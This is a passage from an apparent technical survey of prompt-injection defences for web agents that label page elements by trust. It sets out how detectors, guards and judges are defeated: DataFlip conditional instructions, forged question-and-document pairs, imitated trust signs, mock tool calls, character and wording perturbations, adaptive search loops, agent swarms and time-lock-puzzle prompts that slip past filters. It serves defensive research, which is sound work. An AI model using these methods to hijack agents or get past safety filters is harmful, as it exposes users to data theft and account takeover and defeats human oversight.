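Several labelers could vote. If three labelers each made an over-permissive error on 1.3% of elements, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on about 0.05% of elements, or one in 2,000. On ordinary pages, this would be a large improvement. But under attack there is no reason to expect the errors to be independent, because Eve writes one review for all three labelers and can revise it until two of them trust it. Tramèr cites a 2017 paper on image classifiers by He and colleagues whose title gives the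 result: *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*.

Requiring all three labelers to agree before trusting an element would make Eve's job harder. But if each labeler admits only 83% of the elements it should, unanimity could reduce this to 57%. Prismata's rule of taking the lower of two permissions is like a unanimous vote between two labelers, except that they receive different inputs and answer different questions. That difference helps more than an extra vote would, because if one of the two never receives Eve's text, she cannot get past it by rewording.

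#### Is labelling easier than acting?

On ordinary pages, labeling seems to be easier than acting as an agent, because a labeler answers one closed question about one element, while an agent has to plan and carry out a whole task. GPT-5.4-nano scored 16.0% as a web agent on WebArena, compared with 33.6% for the full GPT-5.4, yet Villa and Tan found it had the highest precision of their six labelers.

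But how easy it is depends on the setup. Seip and colleagues tested UCM's method, in which a model writes rules for untrusted regions, with the text removed and no attacker. Rules written by Qwen3.8-27B left 44.1% of the items containing untrusted free text visible, and rules written by GPT-5.6-Luna left 36.7% visible. With SA-CUA's method, in which the model identifies trusted regions and everything else is hidden, the same two models left none visible. Seip and colleagues were comparing a rival system with their own, using their own broad definition of user-generated content, but the gap is very large.

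Even when labelling is easy on average, an attacker will look for the cases where it is hard. Researchers in image classification once hoped that a simpler task would also be easier to do robustly, but a theorem in that field counts against this.

### What theory adds

After years of difficulty building robust classifiers, many researchers turned to detectors, which are classifiers that can also reject a suspicious input instead of classifying it. Tramèr proved that the option to reject helps surprisingly little, even though detection looks easier because a detector doesn't have to work out what an altered image shows. Suppose a detector classifies an original input $x$ correctly and, for every input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct class or rejects. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects and is correct on every input within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$.

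The construction is short. Given a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$, run the detector and use its answer if it gives one. If it rejects, search for any input within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that input. Such an input must exist, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. Whatever input $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

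$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon,$$

and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong class. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector supposedly achieved 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most designers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks and then concluded that the detectors could handle all attacks. Other researchers later broke several of these detectors.

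The search in the theorem's construction is usually far too slow to run, so the theorem does not rule out a practical detector that outperforms every practical classifier. Tramèr argues that we should still be sceptical of such a detector, because a lack of data seems to hold back robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. He points out that this inequality fails for the usual measure for adversarial patches, where the attacker completely controls one region of an image. Eve's control of her review looks more like a patch than like a small change to every pixel. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to labelers on web pages, but the episode is a good reason to distrust near-perfect results from fixed attacks.

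Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that inspect prompts before they reach a language model. A useful filter must let innocent prompts through. They prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter can distinguish from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and that time-lock puzzles exist.

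A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver has to compute

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which is believed to require about $t$ squarings, one after another. The person who made the puzzle chose $n$ as the product of two primes, and knowing those primes provides a shortcut. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request.
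2. She generates an innocent-looking prompt with a small language model. Normally, random numbers would determine which word comes next, but she uses the puzzle and the encrypted request in their place. Both look random, so the prompt looks ordinary.
3. The target model works back from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

The filter has no time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell that the prompt contains a request at all.

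The assumption that the labeler uses less compute than the agent fits trust-derivation pipelines quite well, since designers prefer such labelers. The target model is much less realistic. Ball and colleagues built it to decode such prompts, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them, and give the example of a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts that stole more than \$60 million. They also prove versions of their result against any filter that runs in polynomial time, which includes essentially all practical filters, but those versions require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key.

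Their theorem therefore rules out a method of building fast prompt filters that works for every possible model. It leaves open whether a filter could work for the models people actually use, so it is weaker than Villa and Tan's remark about censoring all content. It also concerns filters that have to recognise harmful requests, whereas a labeler has to determine who could have written the text. If Eve hid a time-lock puzzle in her review, the text would still be inside a review card, and a labeler that decided from the card alone would still mark it as untrusted.

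## How text misleads the model that labels it

Once Eve's words are in the labeler's input, they can mislead it in four ways:

| Failure | What Eve writes in her review | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | An instruction addressed to the labeler | The labeler follows the instruction instead of classifying the review |
| Misdirection | A copy of the labeler's question, followed by some harmless text | The labeler classifies the harmless text, and code gives that label to the review |
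| Imitation | A notice that appears to come from the shop | The labeler takes the notice as evidence of who wrote the review |
| Perturbation | Odd characters, misspellings or synonyms | The labeler no longer recognises the features it relies on |

The experiments described below tested detectors, guards and judges, not trust labelers. Here, a guard is a model that decides whether a text is harmful, and a judge is a model that grades a text's quality. All three assess text that an attacker may have written, as does a labeler whose input includes Eve's review. But a labeler decides who could have written the text, so a trick that makes an attack look harmless may not affect its answer.

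### Obeying the text

Known-answer detection tries to detect injections by checking whether a text stops a model from following an earlier instruction. The defender generates a random key, such as a string of seven letters, and prompts a detector model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. The defender then adds the untrusted text. If it contains no instructions, the model should return the key. If it contains an injection, the model may follow that instead, so a program flags any text for which the model doesn't return the key. DataSentinel, a 2025 version, fine-tunes the detector to be easier to hijack, so that an injection is more likely to stop it from returning the key.

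Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, defeated this test with a conditional instruction. Their attack, DataFlip, tells the model to return the key if the prompt asks for one, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, because it is in the same prompt as her text. The detector finds the key and returns it, so the program passes the text as clean. The agent's prompt contains no request for a key, so the agent carries out the attacker's task.

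Let $\epsilon_1$ be the probability that the detector follows the defender's instruction despite an injection, and $\epsilon_2$ the probability that it follows the injection. An ordinary injection doesn't produce the key, so the detector misses it with probability $\epsilon_1$, and DataSentinel's fine-tuning makes $\epsilon_1$ small. With DataFlip, the detector returns the key whichever instruction it follows:

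$$\Pr[\text{missed}] = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2.$$

If the detector always follows one of the two instructions, this sum is 1 and the detector misses every attack. Making it easier to hijack only moves probability from $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_2$.

Choudhary and colleagues tried DataFlip on DataSentinel's detector, a fine-tuned version of the small model Mistral-7B. They used seven kinds of injected task, with 600 samples of each, and assumed that the attacker knew the wording of the test but not the key. On six of the seven, the detector caught 1.3% to 12.7% of the attacks. It caught 53.5% on text summarisation, which DataSentinel's developers had used in training. When the injected task was sentiment classification and the target was Claude 4 Sonnet, 88.8% of attacks got past the detector and produced the attacker's answer. Without a detector, 93.8% produced the attacker's answer.

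They also report that fine-tuning made the detector much worse against DataFlip, since the original Mistral-7B missed only 4.5% to 11.7% of the attacks. But the original model caught them by flagging nearly everything, including 79% to 100% of clean texts, so the comparison is weaker evidence against fine-tuning than it seems.

Choudhary and colleagues doubt that the test can be repaired. A developer could add DataFlip to the training data, but an attacker can express the same condition in many other ways. Keeping the detector's prompt secret wouldn't help much either, because a request to repeat a key is easy to tell apart from a real task. They recommend asking the model directly whether the text contains an attack, instead of inferring it from whether the model repeats the key. This removes the flaw specific to the test, though the model can still make the ordinary errors of a classifier.

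Prismata's labelers already answer a direct question, so an unmodified DataFlip would not work on them. The conditional instruction is still a concern because the labeler and the agent have different prompts. Eve could write one review that, depending on which prompt contains it, instructs the labeler to assign a trusted label or the agent to reset a password.

### Judging the wrong text

Direct instructions work less well on models that haven't been trained to be easy to hijack. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) took 75 harmful requests that Shieldstral, a small guard model from Mistral, flagged with high confidence. The guard still flagged all 75 after Kanwat added an instruction to disregard the section above. Kanwat then added a forged question and a harmless text to each request, and the guard cleared all 75.

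Shieldstral's prompt has labelled fields for an instruction about how strict to be, a safety question and the document to judge. The field labels are plain text, and the developer's program pastes the untrusted content into the document field unchanged. The attack leaves the harmful request as it is and appends a second question and a harmless decoy document under the same labels. The prompt now contains two pairs of question and document, and Shieldstral seems to grade the last pair. It correctly classifies the decoy as harmless, and the program forwards everything, including the harmful request.

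Several controls support this explanation. A forged document without a question cleared only 9% of the requests, and harmless filler of similar length cleared none. In a smaller comparison with 39 requests, a harmless decoy cleared all of them and a harmful decoy cleared none. A borderline decoy cleared 33%, so the original request still has some influence on the verdict. The forged pair cleared only 15% when Kanwat put it before the request, so order matters too. Kanwat registered the main prediction in advance and tested it on requests unused in earlier runs, which makes the result more convincing than an attack found by trial and error.

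Kanwat also tested five guards with 52 kinds of forgery. Under the most effective kind for each guard, the guards cleared between 93.4% and 100% of the harmful items they had flagged without an attack. These figures overstate the attack's success because the most effective kind was chosen after seeing the results. With a forgery of each guard's own prompt format, chosen beforehand, the guards cleared between 71.7% and 100%. The explanation fits some guards better than others. Google's ShieldGemma cleared about as many items with a harmful decoy as with a harmless one, so it can't have been grading the decoy.

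A labeler could have the same weakness. Suppose Eve ends her review with an imitation of the labeler's question and a copy of the shop's menu. The labeler might correctly say that the menu belongs to the site's developer, and the code would record that label for the review. Asking about one element at a time, as Prismata does, would not prevent this, because the code attaches the answer to the element it asked about.

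Eve might not need to know the labeler's exact prompt. On Shieldstral, a generic safety question worked 89% of the time, and five guessed questions together cleared every request, even though none matched the real one. Some formats are harder to forge. With Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Kanwat cleared only 5 of 40 items by forging the conversation to be judged, but cleared all 40 by forging the entire task, including the policy and the list of categories.

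The obvious repairs did little. Escaping the brackets around the field labels, stripping the labels out of the content and fencing the content off with a random marker each left the attack's success rate on Shieldstral between 88% and 93%. Training worked much better. Kanwat fine-tuned the guard to score a piece of content at least as high as its most harmful part. Let $h(t)$ be the original guard's harm score for a text $t$, and let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the parts of the content $c$. The fine-tuned guard's target score for $c$ is then

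$$\max\{h(c),\, h(s_1),\, \dots,\, h(s_n)\}.$$

Taking the maximum serves the same purpose as the join of integrity labels. It cut the success rate of forgeries kept out of training from 75.0% to between 0.8% and 1.6%.

The training target matters. Kanwat also trained a version to give the attacked content the same score as the original item alone. That version learned to ignore whatever followed a forged pair, and it flagged only 0.8% of cases where harmful text came next. The version trained with the maximum flagged all of them. However, nearly all the forgeries in training came after the request, and a search guided by the trained guard's scores still got 47 of 50 requests past the guard.

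These percentages describe the guards' verdicts, and Kanwat did not test whether an agent would then carry out the requests. They also exclude the harmful items that the guards missed without any attack, which ranged from 10.7% for Qwen3Guard to 72.0% for ShieldGemma. The most dependable defence for a labeler is to keep Eve's text out of the prompt, so that a forged question never reaches the model. SA-CUA does this by replacing text with its length.

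The labeler and the agent can also read different text if the page changes after labelling. To avoid this, Prismata labels a snapshot of the page and gives the agent the same snapshot. Villa and Tan explain that the agent cannot see content that appears later, and has no identifier for clicking it, until Prismata has processed the page again.

### Imitating signs of trust

A labeler has to infer who wrote a text from cues, some of which Eve can copy. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how language models internally represent who is speaking. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role tags, such as user or tool, and trained probes to recognise the tag from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical across tags, the probes could not learn to rely on style. The researchers then applied the probes to text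 whose style conflicted with its tag, and found that the style affected the probes' output more than the tag did. The text's position and plain statements about who was speaking could also mislead the model.

This research concerns roles in a conversation, so it is only indirect evidence about authorship on a web page. But if a labeler also relies on style, Eve might get a trusted label by writing her review in the tone of a shipping notice.

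Bare claims of approval seem to be a weaker attack, at least on guards. Kanwat tried four of them on 200 harmful requests, including a note of approval from a safety team and a fake earlier verdict from the guard. They got between 6% and 19% of the requests approved, compared with 96% for the forged question and document. A labeler may be more vulnerable to such claims. A guard can judge a request harmful regardless of who approved it, whereas a claim that shop staff wrote a notice bears directly on what the labeler has to decide.

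Some cues on a page are easier for an outsider to write than others. On shopping.com, any customer can type that a message comes from the shop or that staff have verified it, so wording is not evidence that a message can be trusted. A heading is better evidence only if customers can't make one, and many sites let users format their posts with headings and bold text. Attributes can contain users' words even though the site's developer created them. In an example from Villa and Tan, an image on the path to the direct-message button has Alice's user-supplied display name as its alternative text.

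Eve usually can't control class names or how elements are nested. Villa and Tan assume that websites sanitise what users post and confine any code in advertisements to isolated frames, so Eve can fill a review card with words but can't close the card early or create an element with a class name of her choice. The sanitising must cover HTML as well as scripts. If a site removed scripts but let users post HTML with their own class names, Eve could still forge a developer's sign.

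The best defence against imitation is to let signs lower trust but never raise it. Prismata caps every label at the parent's, so an official-looking heading inside Eve's review card can't undo the card's untrusted label. In the display-name example, a "user-profile" class comes before the name on the path, so Prismata restricts the button before its labeler reads any user-written text. A forged sign can help Eve only if no developer's sign comes before it.

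### Marking the text as data

In obedience, misdirection and imitation, the model treats Eve's text as an order, a question or a notice instead of as data to classify. One remedy is to mark the text as data. Kanwat's fences did this with punctuation, and message roles offer a more principled way. OpenAI's specification for its models ranks system messages above user messages and gives tool results no authority. A developer could therefore present untrusted text as the result of a tool call that never happened, known as a mock tool call.

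Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, expected that putting untrusted text in mock tool calls would make LLM judges harder to fool. They tested seven models on three tasks: marking maths answers right or wrong, scoring answers from 1 to 10, and picking the better of two answers. For each combination of model, task and prompt layout, an attacker model wrote a text to submit in place of a real answer and revised it over seven rounds, based on its results on 20 questions. They ran 18 of these searches per combination and tested the best text from each on 60 new questions.

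Across 60 comparisons between layouts with and without a mock tool call, the call made the judge clearly easier to fool in 29 and clearly harder to fool in one. The other 30 showed no clear difference. The results were worst when the judge marked maths answers. With the judge's instructions in the system message and the answer in the user message, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average success rate of 57%. When the answer came as a tool result, the rate rose to 91%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 66% to 91%.

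The winning texts in the maths task typically repeated the desired verdict and claimed that someone had already checked the answer, or that the writer had the authority to decide. Gros and Gleave suspect that such claims are more convincing in a tool result because search and calculation results are usually true in training. They also cite Ye and colleagues, who used probes on four advanced models and found that text in a user's style kept 76% to 88% of its "Userness" inside tool tags. The tags therefore did little to change how the models represented the text.

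Written warnings had mixed effects. On GPT-5.4, a warning in the system message that the answer might be manipulative cut the average success rate in the maths task from 43% to 2%. With a mock tool call, the rate was 63% despite the warnings. Across all models and tasks, warnings clearly helped in 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in 3. A developer could reasonably add a warning to a labeler's prompt, but couldn't rely on it.

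The study also found a weakness in the code that read the judge's reply. In the scoring task, this code took the first score in brackets, so an attack could succeed by getting the judge to quote a high score before giving a low one. Reading the last score instead made many attacks much less successful, although mock tool calls still did worse in 11 of 18 comparisons. A labeler that explains its reasoning before giving a label would have the same problem if code read the label from the wrong place. Asking for only the label, in a fixed format, avoids this.

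Gros and Gleave looked for single texts that worked on every question, and they acknowledge that more skilled attackers would probably do better. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with a medium amount of reasoning, the success rate with the mock tool call fell from 97% to 27%. However, the attacker had optimised those texts against the model without reasoning, and new searches might find texts that succeed more often. All of these tests involved judges, so a developer who wants to deliver page content to a labeler through a mock tool call should first measure whether it helps or hurts.

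### Small changes of characters and wording

In a perturbation attack, the attacker makes small changes to a text until the model's label flips, as in older research on altered images. These changes contain no message for the model. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested such attacks on six detectors, including Microsoft's commercial Azure Prompt Shield. They altered characters in twelve ways, for example by inserting invisible characters, substituting lookalike letters or hiding text in the invisible codes that select emoji variants. A small detector may fail to recognise altered text that a large language model can still read.

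The wording techniques took more work than the character techniques. Hackett and colleagues ranked the words in a prompt by their influence on a detector's decision, then replaced the most influential with synonyms or misspellings, checking the result after each change. Five of the six detectors cover prompt injections. The table below gives the share of 476 injections that each of these five missed, averaged over the twelve character techniques and eight wording techniques.

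| Detector | Unaltered | Characters changed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI v1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI v2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | under 1% | 70% | 3% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | under 1% | 88% | 15% |

The first column is needed to interpret the success rates because Hackett and colleagues counted every altered injection that a detector let through as a success. Azure Prompt Shield already missed 41% of the injections before anyone altered them, so a success rate of 72% overstates what the alterations achieved. The alterations did much clearer damage to Meta's and Vijil's detectors. No detector in the table withstood both changed characters and changed wording. Changing characters barely affected Protect AI's second version, but changing the wording made it miss four times as many injections.

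It is less certain that the altered injections would still have worked. Hackett and colleagues checked some of them but say more rigorous measurement is needed. In one of their examples, a request for "sensitive" information about a patient became a request for "specific" information, which is a much weaker attack. The detectors are also old, and those whose size the study gives have fewer than 200 million parameters, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how a current language model would perform as a labeler.

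*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such small changes can matter. The researchers put two harmless exam questions in each prompt and gave the prompts to a Llama 3 model. After fine-tuning with StruQ, a defence that teaches models to ignore instructions in data, the model refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 4% of the second before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to treat the end of a prompt as suspicious, because attacks in its training data tended to appear there.

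Li and colleagues found that detectors also react to particular words. Lakera Guard wrongly rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 58.5% of harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. The words seem to explain only part of this difference, although Li and colleagues attribute it to them. When they removed the words from the same prompts, Lakera Guard still rejected 47.7%, so something else about those prompts must explain most of the gap. The words mattered more for the second version of Protect AI's detector, whose rejection rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8% without them.

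These are all false alarms. A detector that relies on suspicious words probably also misses some attacks that avoid them, but Li and colleagues did not measure how many. For a labeler, false alarms are the less serious error. A labeler that has learned to associate short, impersonal sentences with a site's developers is more dangerous, because Eve can write that way too.

Labelers are probably less vulnerable than detectors to changed characters. Hiding an instruction in an emoji may stop it from looking like an attack, but it doesn't make the review around it look as if the developer wrote it. Code can also remove invisible characters and replace lookalike letters before labelling, then pass the same cleaned text to the agent, so that neither model reads anything hidden from the other. This doesn't work for changes of wording, because code can't reduce every paraphrase to one standard form.

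A detector's confidence scores help an attacker choose which words to change, but Azure Prompt Shield does not reveal its scores. Hackett and colleagues instead ranked the words using the second version of Protect AI's detector, which is openly available, and then sent the altered injections to Azure. This worked better than attacking Azure directly for seven of the eight wording techniques, and one technique's success rate rose from 61.3% to 71.6%. Hiding a labeler's scores therefore gives limited protection if Eve can download a model that makes similar decisions.

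## How repeated probing defeats a labeling defence

Eve can write a review, find out what label it received, and keep changing the wording until the labeler marks a version as trusted. This search works in much the same way against a labeler as against the agents and detectors in the experiments below, although the success rates may differ.

### Knowledge, feedback and query budget

An adaptive attacker's strength depends on what she knows about the defence, what she can observe after each attempt and how many attempts she can make.

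Eve may know only that some of the shop's customers use agents. She may also have read the Prismata paper, which explains what each labelling model receives. At the extreme, she has the labelling model's weights and can calculate how each word affects its answer. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because a defence that depends on a secret design stops working once the design leaks. This convention goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers.

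*The Attacker Moves Second* gives some idea of how much this knowledge helps an attacker. One of the defences it tested, MELON, runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. An automated search given no information about MELON got past it in 76% of cases when the agent was Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers gave the search a full description of MELON, it found a conditional instruction similar to DataFlip, and the success rate rose to 95%.

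Feedback can range from whether the attack worked to a written explanation of why it failed. The query budget is the number of attempts the attacker can make against the defence or a copy of it. The same researchers allowed large budgets because they wanted to know whether successful attacks existed, not how much they cost. They argue that a defence doesn't provide real security if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. Cost still matters in practice, since Eve may give up if the search costs more than Alice's account is worth to her.

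### The attack loop

Against a labeler, the search has five steps:

1. **Propose.** Eve asks a language model to write several versions of her review.
2. **Submit.** She puts each version where it would appear on the page and runs the labeler, or a copy of it.
3. **Observe.** She records the label and anything else the defence reveals.
4. **Score.** She rates how close each version came to getting a trusted label.
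5. **Keep and vary.** She gives the best versions and their scores back to the language model, which proposes new ones.

Several methods that look very different share this structure. An attacker with the target model's weights can use gradients to choose replacement words. Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model to propose better texts. People do something similar when they try a prompt, read the response and edit the prompt. The search method in *The Attacker Moves Second* is a genetic algorithm in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new texts per round. It grouped past attempts by length and diversity and kept the best in each group, so that one promising idea could not displace all the others.

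If Eve learns only that every version failed, she can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and her search becomes guesswork. The researchers therefore had another model read the agent's output and rate each attempt from 1 to 10. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) solved the same problem for one of their attacks by counting the edits that separated the agent's response from the tool call they wanted.

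A labeler that chooses from a few fixed labels gives an attacker little information for comparing failed attempts. But if its answers vary from run to run, the attacker can submit the same review 20 times and count how often it is labeled trusted. A review that is labeled trusted three times is a better starting point for the next attempt than one that never is.

### What the defence reveals

| What Eve observes | What she learns |
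|---|---|
| The agent does or doesn't carry out her instruction | Whether the whole attack worked, but not which stage stopped it |
| The defence blocks an action | The agent read her text and tried to obey it |
| Her review is hidden or read-only | How the labeler classified it |
| A confidence score | Whether the latest change helped |
| An explanation | Which words or cues affected the decision |

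Eve sees very little if she posts a review and waits for strangers' agents to find it. She learns more if she becomes a customer and runs her own agent with the same defence. She can send that agent to the page with her review and check whether the review is still in the text the agent receives.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker generous feedback of this kind. They placed pop-ups with ordinary-looking notices, such as a request to sign in again, on copies of ten websites. The button led to a fake login page, a permission request or a malicious download, but a screenshot did not show where it led. After each failure, a model read the defence's output and rewrote the pop-up or changed the page's background, for up to ten attempts.

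Revising the pop-ups raised the attack's success rate most against SnapGuard, a detector that relies heavily on a measure of how complex the screenshot is. SnapGuard reported the measured values, so the attacker could tell how far each page was from the threshold. Against an agent that reads both screenshots and page elements, the original pop-ups succeeded in 15.9% of runs and the revised ones in 80.6%. The increase may have come from the measurements, from having ten tries, or from both. Across all the defences, the revised pop-ups succeeded in about 92% of runs, but most of the defences had stopped few of the original pop-ups either.

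### Practising on a private copy

If the real defence reveals nothing, Eve can build a copy from the published design and commercial models. She doesn't know exactly what Alice will ask for, but she can invent a hundred plausible shopping tasks and look for a review that works on most of them.

Shi and colleagues showed that this can be cheap. Their attacker wanted to steal private data, such as a passport number, from a conversation she could not see. She wrote made-up conversations with made-up passport numbers and searched for a single text that worked on as many of them as possible. They then tested the text on conversations not used in the search. In every scenario, at least one of their three methods succeeded on more than 70% of these unseen conversations against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0. They estimated that creating a highly successful text cost less than \$10. Eve could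 spread that cost over every customer whose agent reads her review.

The attacker's copy doesn't need to be exact. Zhang and colleagues optimised pages on one small agent, chose ones that worked, and used them unchanged on two other agents. For agents that read page elements, the pages succeeded on average in 84.1% of runs on Gemma 4 and 94.7% on Muse Glimmer. The defences stayed the same in these tests, so the closest evidence about copying a labeler comes from Hackett and colleagues, who used a publicly available detector to prepare attacks on Azure Prompt Shield.

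Attackers can sometimes do better by optimising an attack against a copy of the model without the defence. Shi and colleagues optimised attacks against defended and undefended versions of Gemini 2.0, then tried both kinds on the defended version. The attack optimised against the undefended version did better in eight of 24 comparisons and no better in the other 16. They attribute this to some defences giving the search noisy feedback without making the model much harder to fool. A failed search against such a defence is therefore weak evidence that no successful attack exists.

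### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$, Eve's chance of at least one success passes 50% on the 69th try and reaches 78% by the 150th. A defence that cuts $p$ to 0.1% lowers her chance at 150 tries to 14%, but it returns to 78% after about 1,500 tries.

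Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from her failures has a higher $p$ on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so the formula underestimates her chance of success. It can also overestimate it, because some targets may be impossible to break. Suppose $p$ is 2% on half of a site's pages and zero on the other half. The average is still 1%, but after 150 tries per page she will have broken only about 48% of the pages, and she can never break more than half.

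#### The agent swarm

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured how resistance falls as the query budget grows. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools from one domain, such as tutoring, to carry out a user's request. The attacker controls part of the last tool result and tries to make the agent call an unrelated tool, such as one that logs the user's blood pressure. The attack succeeds only if the agent's next turn contains the right call with essentially the right arguments. Kurakin and colleagues made the unwanted calls harmless, because a model may refuse a dangerous action without being good at ignoring planted instructions.

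For each scenario, the attacker was a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent could make 20 attempts, for a maximum of 320 queries. An attempt earned partial credit if it led to a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments. The agents could look up the best texts so far on a leaderboard and leave notes for each other on a whiteboard. They also started with descriptions of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model.

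Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models they attacked. With Argon also driving the attackers, it resisted in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and 66% at the maximum of 320. Fitting a constant $p$ to the first figure gives

$$p = 1 - 0.87^{1/150} \approx 0.093\%.$$

At that rate, Argon would still have resisted in 74% of scenarios after 320 queries, and resistance would not have fallen to 66% until

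$$150 \times \frac{\ln 0.66}{\ln 0.87} \approx 448 \text{ queries}.$$

The same calculation for the other models gives a mixed picture:

| Model under attack | Resisted at 150 queries | Constant-$p$ prediction for 320 | Resisted at 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 74% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 8% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 0.2% | 1% |
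| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | under 0.1% | 1% |

Argon's resistance declined faster than the formula predicts, as it would if the swarm was learning. In 87 scenarios, the first 150 queries all failed. The swarm succeeded in 21 of those within the next 170 queries, whereas a constant $p$ predicts about 13. With only 100 scenarios, some of that gap could be chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash's results matched the prediction. Each of the four weakest models resisted every attack in one scenario where the swarm should have succeeded, but a badly built scenario would have the same effect.

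Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence of learning. Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without a list of strategies, and at 150 queries the target resisted in 35% of scenarios. When the attackers could record each success and reuse the idea in later scenarios, resistance dropped to 5%. Eve's experience with one shop's labeler should likewise help her attack the next shop's.

The value of $p$ depends on the attacker as well as the defence. In the main comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from swarms driven by three smaller Gemini models at 150 queries. A developer who had tested only against those swarms would have estimated $p$ at zero. These figures are for bare models, because the researchers turned off Google's external protections for the Gemini models.

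### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter text with a detector, and others, such as DataSentinel and MELON, rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. Most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

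The four detectors are the most relevant to labelers, because each is a separate model that reads the attacker's text and classifies it. After every attempt, the search received the detector's verdict and confidence score. The table gives results for two agents on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard injection, and the median number of queries is calculated only from cases where the search succeeded.

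| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the detectors let at least 90% of the attacks through, and the attacker needed a median of 8 to 17 extra queries. PIGuard did better, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases. The fixed attack never worked on that model, even without a detector, so a developer who had run only the fixed attack would have thought that the agent needed no defence.

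The search could make up to 800 queries per case, but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. A target that withstands one attacker may still be vulnerable to another, and people broke targets that the search did not. The researchers ran a competition with more than 500 participants and \$20,000 in prizes, in which contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each submission. On 29 scenarios that both groups attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario. The best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

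Most individual submissions still failed. In one challenge that combined MELON with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. But if attempts were independent, a 0.4% success rate would still give an 87% chance of at least one success in 500 submissions.

### Nine configurations and a filter that held

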